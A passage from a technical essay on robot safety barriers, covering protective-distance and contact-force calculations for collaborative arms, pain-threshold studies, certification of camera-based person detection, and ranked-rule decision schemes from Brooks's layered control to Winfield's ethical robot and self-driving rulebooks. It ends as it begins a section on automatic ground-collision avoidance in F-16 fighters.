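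With speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to be at a standstill before a walking person can reach it. The calculation resembles the one for placing a light curtain, but it adds the robot's own movement towards the person. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the protective distance in ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms. If the two measurement uncertainties count as one term and the arm brakes steadily, the sum is:

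*D* = *w*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *vs*/2 + *C* + *Z*

Here *w* is the person's walking speed, *v* is the robot's speed towards the person, *r* is the robot's reaction time and *s* is its stopping time. *C*, the intrusion allowance, is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so *w* multiplies both times. The robot moves at full speed while it reacts and at half speed on average while it brakes.

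The table applies the formula to a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The faster robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop and the slower one takes 0.1 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
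| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement uncertainties | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Protective distance** | **1.19 m** | **0.66 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance at the higher speed. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. The person's shorter walk accounts for 0.32 of the 0.53 metres saved, and the robot's own movement accounts for the other 0.21.

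Designers usually turn the formula into three zones around the arm, as Pupa and colleagues describe. The arm runs at full speed while people stay in the outer zone, slows when somebody enters the middle zone and stops when somebody enters the inner one. The designers calculate each boundary once, for the worst case they expect.

The formula gives the distance between the person and the nearest part of the robot, so it protects people only if the builders measure that same distance. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a camera system around a UR3, a small arm. They assumed a robot speed of 0.5 metres per second, a reaction time of 28 milliseconds and a stopping time of 400 milliseconds. They left out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainties, and calculated a protective distance of 0.8 metres.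 But they measured it from the robot's base, and the arm with its gripper can reach 0.66 metres from there. At full stretch, the gripper would be only 0.14 metres from a person at the boundary.

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues reply that the arm never stretched that far in its routine. They also calculate that a person would need 86 milliseconds to cross the gap, while the arm took 76 milliseconds on average to stop with two people in view, which leaves a margin of 10 milliseconds. But they measured the stopping time from when the system sent out the person's position, so it excludes the time needed to take the picture and find the person in it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second has 33 milliseconds between pictures, so the margin may not exist.

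### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch people, which suits jobs such as handing over parts. The barrier is a limit on contact force, but designers need to convert it into a speed limit, because a fast arm has already struck the person by the time its sensors detect the contact.

The conversion treats the collision as a moving mass that hits a spring. Suppose that an arm with an effective mass *m*₁ (the mass a person would feel at the point of contact) strikes a body part with an effective mass *m*₂ at a speed *v*. Part of the energy goes into pushing the body part away. The rest, ½*μv*², compresses the tissue, where *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) is called the reduced mass. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within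 its limit:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

DGUV limits the force on a hand or chest to 140 newtons when the arm clamps it, and to 280 newtons when the arm hits it briefly and it is free to move. The springs that represent the body in tests have a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 25 for the chest. Engineers who use ISO/TS 15066 commonly take the effective mass as 0.6 kilograms for a hand and 40 kilograms for a chest. The table applies these values to an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

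| | Free hand | Free chest | Hand trapped against a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit for the impact | 280 N | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 8 kg | 10 kg |
| **Highest speed** | **1.36 m/s** | **0.63 m/s** | **0.32 m/s** |

The arm may strike a free hand at more than twice the speed allowed for the chest, although the force limits are equal and the hand is stiffer. A hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside before much energy goes into the tissue. For the same reason, doubling the arm's effective mass to 20 kilograms lowers the limit for a free hand only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres per second, while the limit for the chest falls from 0.63 to 0.48.

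A hand trapped against a table cannot move aside, so the calculation uses the robot's full 10 kilograms and the speed limit falls to less than a quarter of the limit for a free hand. Even that lower limit is optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the push from the motors, and after the first peak the force must fall below 140 newtons. According to DGUV, the clamping of hands and forearms determines the design in most installations. A designer who wants a faster arm may therefore gain more by widening the gaps where a hand could get caught than by changing the software. A trapped person must also always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

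A force limit alone would permit a light push from a sharp corner, so ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure. DGUV (2019) combines the two limits in a single curve, on which the permitted force rises with the contact area up to the force limit. On the back of the hand, where the pressure limit is about 200 newtons per square centimetre, the two limits meet at a contact area of 0.7 square centimetres. If only 0.2 square centimetres touch the skin, the arm may push with no more than 40 newtons. These figures assume even pressure, and a real edge concentrates it further.

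The calculation gives a starting value, and technicians then measure the finished installation. They drive the arm into a force sensor mounted on a spring, with a padded plate and a pressure-sensitive film in front. If the reading is too high, they lower the arm's speed or its force setting and measure again. If the pressure is still too high, somebody has to redesign the tool with larger surfaces or padding. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) warns that many installations exceed the limits unnecessarily because their safety settings are wrong.

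DGUV recommends a yearly inspection, and new measurements after changes such as a new program. This could become burdensome if the arm has a learned controller, which may change its movements often. Instead of measuring each new movement, technicians could test the worst case that the fixed limits permit, at the highest speed and in the tightest gap. The limits would then always have to be low enough to keep that worst case safe, even when the arm is making less dangerous movements.

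### Where the pain limits come from

The pressure limits come from a study that DGUV commissioned at the University Medical Center in Mainz. The researchers applied pressure to 29 points on the bodies of 100 people from industry and the general public, and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain.

The limit for each point is the third quartile of these pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the people began to feel pain at or below it. An arm that presses at the limit may therefore cause slight pain in most people. That seems acceptable for rare accidental contact, but less so if the arm bumps a worker fifty times a shift.

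The force limits rest on weaker evidence. IFA derived them from 180 publications and intended them to be below the threshold for even minor injuries. The factor of two for brief impacts comes from two older studies. In 2017 DGUV considered this factor cautious enough, because the literature usually gives one above two.

Later experiments suggest that it was not cautious enough for the trunk. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, object that nobody had tested the existing limits on people. This is true of the force limits and spring stiffnesses, but the Mainz researchers did measure the pressure limits on people. From 2015 to 2019, Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, struck more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms and pinched them with a pressing device. A foam-covered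 disc 30 millimetres across represented a blunt contact, and an aluminium square with 14-millimetre sides and rounded edges represented a sharper one.

The table compares the force limits for brief impacts from these tests with the limits of 2016.

| Body part | Limit in ISO/TS 15066 | Limit from the Fraunhofer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N |
| Chest muscle | 280 N | 120 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 80 N |
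| Thigh muscle | 440 N | 220 N |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N |
| Palm | 280 N | 360 N |
| Pad of the forefinger | 280 N | 410 N |

The new force limit and stiffness for the breastbone would reduce the 10-kilogram arm's permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.24 metres per second. For the back of the hand, the permitted speed would rise slightly, from 1.36 to about 1.5 metres per second, because the tests also found the tissue softer. Part of the difference may arise because the older force limits refer to injury and the newer tests mainly to pain. Still, a fixed limit can be in force for years before anyone tests it experimentally. IFA's 2022 guide already uses the new values. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide and therefore not the best authority, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the old ones.

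The experiments also leave gaps. Behrens and Zimmermann wanted data on people of working age, so their results do not cover children or the very old. The Fraunhofer researchers did not strike anybody on the neck muscle because they considered it too dangerous, and its stiffness value is an estimate from another study. Under DGUV's guide, designers should lay out the workplace so that the arm cannot reach a person's head, and the eyes and larynx must never be points of contact.

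Pain thresholds also do not measure what it is like to work next to the arm all day. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a review of the standards, argues that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 focus on collisions and seldom address nervousness, fatigue or inattention. These are unpleasant and could also lead to accidents. A worker startled by the arm may pull a hand back into a gap that the designers thought nobody would reach into.

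### Too cautious and too blind

Pupa and colleagues complain that fixed zones are too cautious because they slow an arm even when it is moving away from the person. In the formula itself, *v* is the robot's speed towards the person, so the two terms for the robot's travel drop out when the arm is moving away, and the distance in the first example falls from 1.19 metres to 0.94. The excess caution comes from turning the formula into zones, which have to suit an arm that might be moving in any direction.

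Fixed zones also keep the arm slower than necessary between the boundaries. In the earlier example, the arm would have to stay at 0.25 metres per second whenever the person was between 0.66 and 1.19 metres away. If the stopping time is proportional to the speed, the formula allows about 0.78 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, about three times as fast. The arm could use this speed if its controller recalculated the limit continuously.

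The person's speed is the largest item in the sum, and most systems do not measure it. A system that knew the person was standing still could leave out the 0.64 metres of walking, but the person could suddenly start moving. If they accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, they would cover 0.16 metres during the 0.4 seconds that the robot takes to react and stop. Pupa and colleagues assume that people change speed slowly compared with the robot, which may hold for a worker walking past but not for one who lunges to catch a falling part.

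Fixed zones can also be too small. They assume that everybody walks at 1.6 metres per second, but a person running at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres instead of 1.19. The zones also do not adapt to the task or to what the arm is carrying. Designers can enlarge them to suit the fastest person and the worst load, but the arm then stops even more often.

*6G Empowering Future Robotics* (Ghassemian, Meseguer Valenzuela and colleagues, 2026) calls fences and hard speed limits effective but overly conservative. It proposes dynamic safety zones, which would change continuously with the robot's speed and path, the task, the surroundings and the people nearby. A zone that depends only on positions and speeds still applies one fixed formula to changing measurements, so it is not a context-aware safeguard. If the zone also depends on the task and its hazards, a person or a system has to judge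 what those hazards are.

### Experiments with graded and moving zones

In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025) measured how much time graded zones save compared with stopping whenever a person is in view. A UR16e, a larger arm from the same maker as the UR3, moved back and forth six times, which took 60 seconds without interruption. A camera with a neural network detected people. After the first cycle, a person spent 10 seconds at the edge of the picture, 10 seconds in the middle, where the arm was, and 10 more at the edge, then left.

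In one version, the arm stopped whenever the camera detected the person. In another, it ran at half speed while the person was at the edge and stopped only when the person was in the middle. A third version used the same zones but changed speed more smoothly. The researchers report each result as an efficiency, with 60 seconds as 100 per cent. The times in the table are calculated from these efficiencies, assuming that efficiency means the ideal time divided by the actual time.

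| Method | Efficiency | Time for six cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is in view | 61.8% | about 97 s |
| Graded zones | 66.7% | about 90 s |
| Graded zones with smoothed speed | 64.5% | about 93 s |

Graded zones saved about 7 seconds, but smoothing lost 3 of them. The zones could have saved at most about 10 seconds, because the arm ran at half speed for the 20 seconds that the person spent at the edge. The result depends heavily on the script. If the person had stayed in the middle for all 30 seconds, the zones would have saved nothing.

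The comparison also provides little evidence about dynamic zones, because both versions with zones used fixed bands of the camera picture. The middle half was always the stop zone, wherever the arm was. Pippera Badguna and colleagues report that the system avoided collisions in 98 per cent of cases for all three versions. They do not explain how many trials this covers or what happened in the other 2 per cent of cases, which matter more for a safety function than the 7 seconds.

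Amaya-Mejía and colleagues designed a zone that moves with the arm. In this mode, a person may enter the inner zone, and the arm stops only if the person comes within 0.2 metres of its wrist or elbow. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in an eighth of a second, so the system would have to detect the person and stop the arm within that time. The stopping time they took from the robot's manual is more than three times as long, although the arm stopped much faster in their tests. They ran all those tests with fixed zones, so they have no cycle times or stop counts for the moving zone.

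Pupa and colleagues built a system, which they tried on an industrial arm, that tracks the person and calculates the highest speed at which the formula allows each part of the arm to move toward them. It then multiplies the speed of the whole movement by the highest factor between 0 and 1 that the limits permit, while the arm stays on its planned path. The system can always stop the arm by setting the factor to 0. If the factor falls too low for the work to be efficient, a second program plans a new path around the person.

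A fair comparison would run the same job on the same arm with fixed zones and then with moving ones, while people repeated the same movements. It should record the cycle time, the number of stops and how often the distance fell below what the formula requires. Without that last figure, a system could appear efficient because it let people come too close.

### Certifying a sensor that recognises people

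Dynamic zones depend on detecting where people are and sometimes how fast they are moving. A light curtain or laser scanner reacts to any object, whether a person or a trolley. A camera with a neural network has to recognise the person, and the network can fail to do so even when every component works perfectly.

DGUV expects the safety functions of a collaborative robot to reach performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers can calculate this failure rate for relays and processors, but not for a neural network that fails to detect people, and ISO 13849-1 provides no alternative method.

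The alternative is to test the network for long enough. Engineers need about 3 million hours of operation without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours. A thousand cameras running day and night would take about four months to collect that much. They would have to watch real people at work throughout, and somebody would have to check that they had missed nobody. If engineers then retrained the network, the old hours might no longer count.

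Published detection rates are far from this level. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues hand-labelled the people in a 900-frame video and compared the labels with the system's output. The system placed people correctly in 91.5 per cent of cases in the inner zone, 81.9 per cent in the middle zone and 57.4 per cent in the outer zone. In most errors, the system had not detected the person at all. In the outer zone, this was partly because the camera had no depth data at the borders of the picture.

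A miss in one frame does not have to lead to an accident, because the next frame follows a moment later and a tracking program estimates the person's position in the meantime. If misses were independent, the system would overlook a person in the inner zone three times in a row only about 6 times in 10,000. The true rate is probably higher, because a person who is hard to see in one frame due to poor light or an unusual posture is likely to remain hard to see in the next.

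Even a sensible software setting can make a robot less safe. *Monitoring RAS operation*, a guide by Wang, Wang and colleagues from a University of York programme, describes a camera system that gives each detected object a confidence score. The system discards every detection scoring below 80 per cent. This prevents false alarms, but it also means that the system ignores a person detected with 79 per cent confidence. A cautious design would slow the arm in such a case. The guide does allow for errors in the camera's calibration by enlarging the area around each person by up to 15 centimetres. It also warns that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be the only safety system.

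Timing has to be certain as well. Ghassemian and colleagues want each connection that carries safety data to have a stated maximum delay, a required reliability, a minimum update rate and a plan for when the network cannot meet them. They expect future mobile networks to lose between one message in 100,000 and one in 10 million. At a thousand messages a second, that is one lost message every 100 seconds at the higher loss rate and one about every 3 hours at the lower. If a fail-safe arm stopped for every lost message, it would lose much of the time that dynamic zones are supposed to save. Designers therefore have to decide how many messages in a row the arm can miss before it stops, and add the resulting delay to the robot's reaction time.

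A robot arm can avoid some excess caution without a network that recognises people. Its joint sensors measure its speed and direction, and a laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object of any kind. With these measurements, the arm can speed up as it moves away from the object, though it will occasionally stop for a trolley.

An uncertified camera can also supplement a certified barrier, for example by slowing the arm when somebody runs towards it. If the camera misses the runner, the fixed zones still apply, so nobody is worse off than they would be without the camera. But a camera used this way can only restrict the arm further. To let the arm move faster or come closer than the fixed zones allow, designers have to rely on the camera to detect people correctly, so the camera itself needs certification.

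## Robots governed by ranked rules

The limits on a collaborative arm rarely conflict, because each can only slow or stop the arm. A mobile robot's rules may call for conflicting movements. For example, one rule may require the robot to back away from a person, while another requires it to stay off the stairs behind it. Its designers then need a rule that determines which of the two takes priority.

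### Layered control

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes an early robot of this kind, built at MIT. Most mobile robots of the time sensed, updated a model of the world, planned and moved, in sequence. Brooks instead divided the control system into layers that run at the same time, each adding a complete behaviour. The lowest layer, level 0, makes the robot avoid contact with objects. Level 1 makes it wander about, and level 2 makes it head for distant places.

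Each layer consists of small programs that exchange messages over "wires", and a higher layer overrides a lower one by connecting to these wires. It can inhibit a program's output, blocking it for a fixed time, or suppress a program's input, replacing the normal signal with another. For example, level 0 steers the robot away from obstacles. When level 1 has a direction to wander in, it suppresses that steering command and substitutes a heading that combines the direction with the push away from obstacles. If level 1 sends nothing, level 0 goes on steering as before.

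Safety is therefore in the bottom layer, which a badly designed upper layer could override. In Brooks's robot, the upper layers replace the steering command but not the separate signal that halts the robot when an object is straight ahead.

A robot vacuum cleaner runs programs ranked by priority. One program drives the vacuum across the floor to clean. When the bumper touches a chair leg, another program takes over, backs the vacuum off and turns it. Cliff sensors shine infrared light at the floor, and if too little light comes back, a third program overrides the others and makes the vacuum stop and reverse. The cliff program has the highest priority because a fall down the stairs does more damage than a bump.

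The vacuum doesn't need a map or the ability to recognise stairs for this, so it can react very quickly. If it moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 20 milliseconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops within 3 centimetres, so the cliff sensors only have to sit that far ahead of the wheels. Brooks reports that his robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, although the people around it were careful to move slowly.

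Layered robots can also oscillate. If the cliff program overrides the cleaning program for only a tenth of a second, a vacuum reversing at 0.2 metres per second backs away 2 centimetres. The cleaning program then drives it forward to the edge again, and the vacuum may keep repeating this until its battery runs out. A longer override and a turn in a random direction usually break the cycle.

Brooks's robot sometimes got stuck. Its level 1 program treats each obstacle as a force that pushes the robot away and the goal as a force that pulls it. The program adds the forces and ignores the total if it is too small. When a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, the push and the pull nearly cancelled out and the robot stood still. The priorities alone would not have freed it, but a separate program that checks whether the robot has been idle for a few seconds started a search for a new goal.

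### Strict ranking

Unlike layering, which only settles which program controls the motors, strict ranking compares how bad the outcomes would be. Any violation of a higher rule outweighs all violations of the rules below it. The program compares two options on the top rule and picks the one that breaks it less. It compares them on the next rule only if they tie exactly on the first, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order.

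The best-known ranked list of rules for robots is fictional. Isaac Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second law requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either. In "Runaround", the 1942 story that introduced the laws, a robot weighs them against each other instead of following a strict ranking. Its third law is unusually strong, and it receives a casually worded order to fetch something from a dangerous place. At a certain distance from the danger, the second and third laws balance, and the robot runs in circles there, a fault much like the one at Brooks's wall. Under a strict ranking, it would have obeyed the order and probably been destroyed.

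A strict ranking causes trouble when an option breaks the top rule only slightly. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has three rules, in this order: keep at least 1 metre from people, do not damage property, and deliver on time. A person steps out of a doorway when the robot is moving too fast to stop. It can hold its course and pass slightly closer than 1 metre, or swerve into a trolley of laboratory equipment. The ranking requires it to swerve.

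| Option | Intrusion into the 1-metre zone | Damage to property |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 1 cm | none |
| Swerve | none | €20,000 |

The program compares the options on the top rule, finds that swerving breaks it less, and wrecks the trolley without comparing the damage. It would make the same choice if the intrusion were 1 millimetre and the damage €1 million, even though the person would hardly notice the difference and the robot's sensors might not measure it reliably.

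Most designers avoid this by giving each rule a weight and adding up the penalties. At 100 points per centimetre of intrusion and 1 point per euro of damage, the penalty is 100 points for holding course and 20,000 for swerving, so the robot holds its course. But if holding course meant hitting the person, the intrusion would be 100 centimetres and the penalty 10,000 points. That is still less than the penalty for hitting the trolley, so the robot would hit the person to save the equipment. A higher weight for people would prevent this collision, but whatever the weight, a large enough amount of damage would outweigh it.

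### Keeping other robots out of a hole

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, tested a robot that puts the safety of others above its own. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square. The main robot, named A after Asimov, had the position of the hole and a goal beyond it. Another robot, H, stood in for a person. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. It did turn away from anything directly in its path, so A could save H only by getting in its way.

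Every half second, a simulator on a laptop predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 movements A could make. Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with a simpler case of four movements, in which 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| A's movement | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
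| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The rule selects the movement that is least dangerous for the person. If all movements are equally safe for the person, it selects the one that is safest for robot A. Here it selects "ahead and right", and A bumps into the person to keep them out of the hole. A barrier that treats standing still as the safe state would have let the person fall. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule resembles Asimov's first law, but they do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

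A avoided the hole in every run on its own, and intercepted the other robot every time when only one was in danger. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the experiment 33 times. According to the paper, A saved at least one robot in about 58 per cent of these runs and both in 9 per cent. Winfield gives the matching counts in a blog post about the experiment (2014): A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

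In each of those 14 runs, A had enough time to save one of the two robots. Winfield says the videos show what he calls dithering, in which A starts towards one robot, turns to the other almost immediately, and loses too much time to reach either.

### The rule and the decision procedure

The rule contributed to the failure because it minimises danger to people but does not specify whom to help when two people are in equal danger. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought ethicists, rather than engineers, should choose it. Even without one, A would have saved one of the two robots if it had kept to either choice.

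The tie led to 14 complete failures because A's program chose again every half second with no memory of its previous choice, so a tiny change in the robots' positions could reverse the decision. In one run, the program detected the danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds and made about ten decisions before the 10.5-second mark, by which time A had missed its chance.

The way the program scored movements may also have contributed. Instead of the simple if-then rule, the program used forces like those in Brooks's robot. One force pulled A towards its goal, and a stronger one pulled it towards a robot in danger. Two robots in danger could pull A to a point between them. The experiment did not separate this effect from the lack of memory.

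Solving these two problems doesn't require a different ranking. The program could choose one of the two robots at random and keep to that choice until that robot was safe or could no longer be saved. A commenter on Winfield's post pointed out that the robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* do this. The simulator's errors shrink as A gets closer to H, so the program should keep its target fixed but continue to recalculate its route. A would still often lack the time to save both robots, but it should rarely lose both.

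*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) rebuilt the program with a strict ranking instead of forces. The new program keeps only the actions that do the least harm to humans, then, among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield checked it with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. The test had four actions, each of which could lead to any mix of four bad outcomes, giving 65,536 combinations. In all of them, the program chose an action that let a human fall into the hole only if every other action did so too.

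But in a simulation on a five-by-five grid, one of two humans never fell into the hole and the other fell in 72 per cent of the time. The robot's first move, before it could detect that anyone was in danger, took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second human. The program evaluates only one action ahead, so it could not take into account that this move would leave it unable to help. The proof shows that the program ranks the available actions correctly, but it does not guarantee that any of them is good.

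Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that their ranking cannot allow a trivial breach, such as a robot moving slightly too close to a human to avoid being destroyed. The ranking treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a more flexible ranking, in which designers do not have to rank every rule against every other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

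Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that gives every outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. The formula affects how a car behaves when it cannot fully comply. If a rule for a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour gives a score of 1 for any speeding, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment gains nothing by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

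Designers can relate two rules in three ways, and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each:

- **Ranked:** avoiding collisions comes before using the turn signals correctly.
- **Tied:** staying on the drivable surface is as important as respecting the direction of the lane.
- **Incomparable:** nobody has stated an order between the safety of property and the safety of animals.

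The program then compares outcomes, counting outcome *x* as at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less. If the rules are ranked in a single order, this is the same as strict ranking. If some rules are tied or incomparable, sometimes neither outcome is at least as good as the other, and the rulebook then allows both.

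For example, suppose a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle. It can wait, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane marking to leave more room. If the top rule is to avoid getting blocked, and the rules for staying in the lane and leaving enough room are not ranked against each other, both ways of passing are better than waiting, and the manufacturer can choose between them. When Censi and colleagues ranked the lane rule higher, the planner for their research car stayed in the lane. When they ranked the clearance rule higher, it crossed the marking.

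Tied rules leave the same freedom at first, but designers may merge them into a single score, such as a weighted sum. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares the worst violation within a tied group. Trade-offs between rules therefore return, but only within one rank. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort, no amount of comfort can make up for a collision.

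Wongpiromsarn and Slutsky, now both at Iowa State University, extended the framework with Emilio Frazzoli of ETH Zürich in a journal paper published in February 2026. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* describes their objections to the usual methods. Weighting makes safety one more factor to trade off and hides the trade-off in a single number. Hard constraints, which the robot may never break, give no answer when every option breaks one of them. A rulebook still identifies the least bad options, and investigators can check after an accident whether the robot followed its ranking. The university also reports that the team's algorithms outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods fail, but it gives no figures.

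In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, changing how the rules were ranked changed which vehicle the car hit. The planner had to respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

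The planner accepted a harder crash to avoid being at fault, though a passenger might well prefer the slower crash. This may be defensible if the difference in speed was small, but the ranking would have required the same choice if the difference had been large.

### Thresholds for each rule

Rulebooks do not by themselves solve the problem of the trivial breach. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) explains that an improvement on a higher-priority rule compensates for a worse violation of a lower one. The definition sets no minimum size for the improvement. To address this, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a threshold. The program counts only the amount by which a violation exceeds the threshold and treats everything below it as equally acceptable, so lower rules can determine the choice between the remaining options.

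The table applies the three methods to the hospital robot, with a threshold of 5 centimetres for the distance rule.

| Intrusion if the robot holds its course | Strict ranking | Weighted sum | Ranking with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | Swerves | Holds course | Holds course |
| 6 cm | Swerves | Holds course | Swerves |
| 100 cm (hits the person) | Swerves | Holds course | Swerves |

The threshold gives a sensible result in the first and last rows. At 6 centimetres, however, the robot wrecks the trolley to avoid exceeding the threshold by one centimetre. The sharp boundary has moved from 100 centimetres to 95, which helps only if the designers have a good reason for the new number, for example that people start to get hurt at closer distances.

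A robot also has to choose before it knows how people will move, so each rule needs a measure of risk. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of a collision that transfers 500 joules to a pedestrian. The average over all outcomes is 5 joules, the average over the worst 5 per cent is 100 joules, and the worst case is 500 joules. If the threshold is 50 joules, the plan is acceptable by the first measure and unacceptable by the other two. Wongpiromsarn's framework lets designers choose a different measure for each rule, but it does not specify which to use.

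Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds plans under such rules. For each rule on the list, in order, it keeps all the plans that meet the threshold, or those that come closest if none does. To avoid testing every plan, it divides the range of plans into boxes, tests the plan at the centre of each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain a good enough plan. If it runs out of time, it returns the best plan found so far, with a limit on how far that plan could be from the optimum.

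She tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated highway merge with rules on collisions, rear braking, following distance and comfort. The tests show that the method can work when the traffic model is right, but not how often a real car's model is wrong.

### What designers still have to list

Designers have to write down every rule, along with a formula for its violations, its rank, its measure of risk and its threshold. They need a model that predicts how people will respond to the robot. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm also requires a known limit on how quickly each risk can change from one plan to a similar one. If designers set that limit too low, the algorithm may discard the best plan.

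The list of rules can become long. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in the software that drove nuTonomy's cars in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, far too many to rank one by one, so they proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups.

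Leaving rules unranked relative to each other only postpones some of this work. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm first converts the rulebook into a single ranked list, which is always possible without contradicting the original order, so a person or the conversion program still has to rank property against animals. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. According to Iowa State University, the law could set these base priorities and manufacturers could add their own below them, such as whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb.

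Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some less critical rules from data, such as how much room local drivers leave when they pass an obstacle. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if somebody tampers with the data, because the fixed safety rules stay at the top. This is a good use of a fixed ranking, but the claim holds only if the safety rules cover the relevant hazard and the car's sensors and predictions supply the right values. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, a plan that runs her over scores 0 on the collision rule, and the learned rules further down determine which way the car goes.

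## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety barrier in some fighter aircraft. It takes the controls from a trained pilot and pulls the aircraft away from the ground at the last moment if the pilot does not. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014.

The system prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, a story for the US Air Force's research laboratory, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots are disoriented or too focused on a target. Others are unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from their heads.

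*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. He could not hear the recorded warning to pull up or his instructor, who shouted "recover" over the radio three times. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

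### From the predicted path to the return of control

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors. It uses the aircraft's navigation data and a digital map that stores the height of the ground at regular points. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by NASA's manager for the project, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the following steps:

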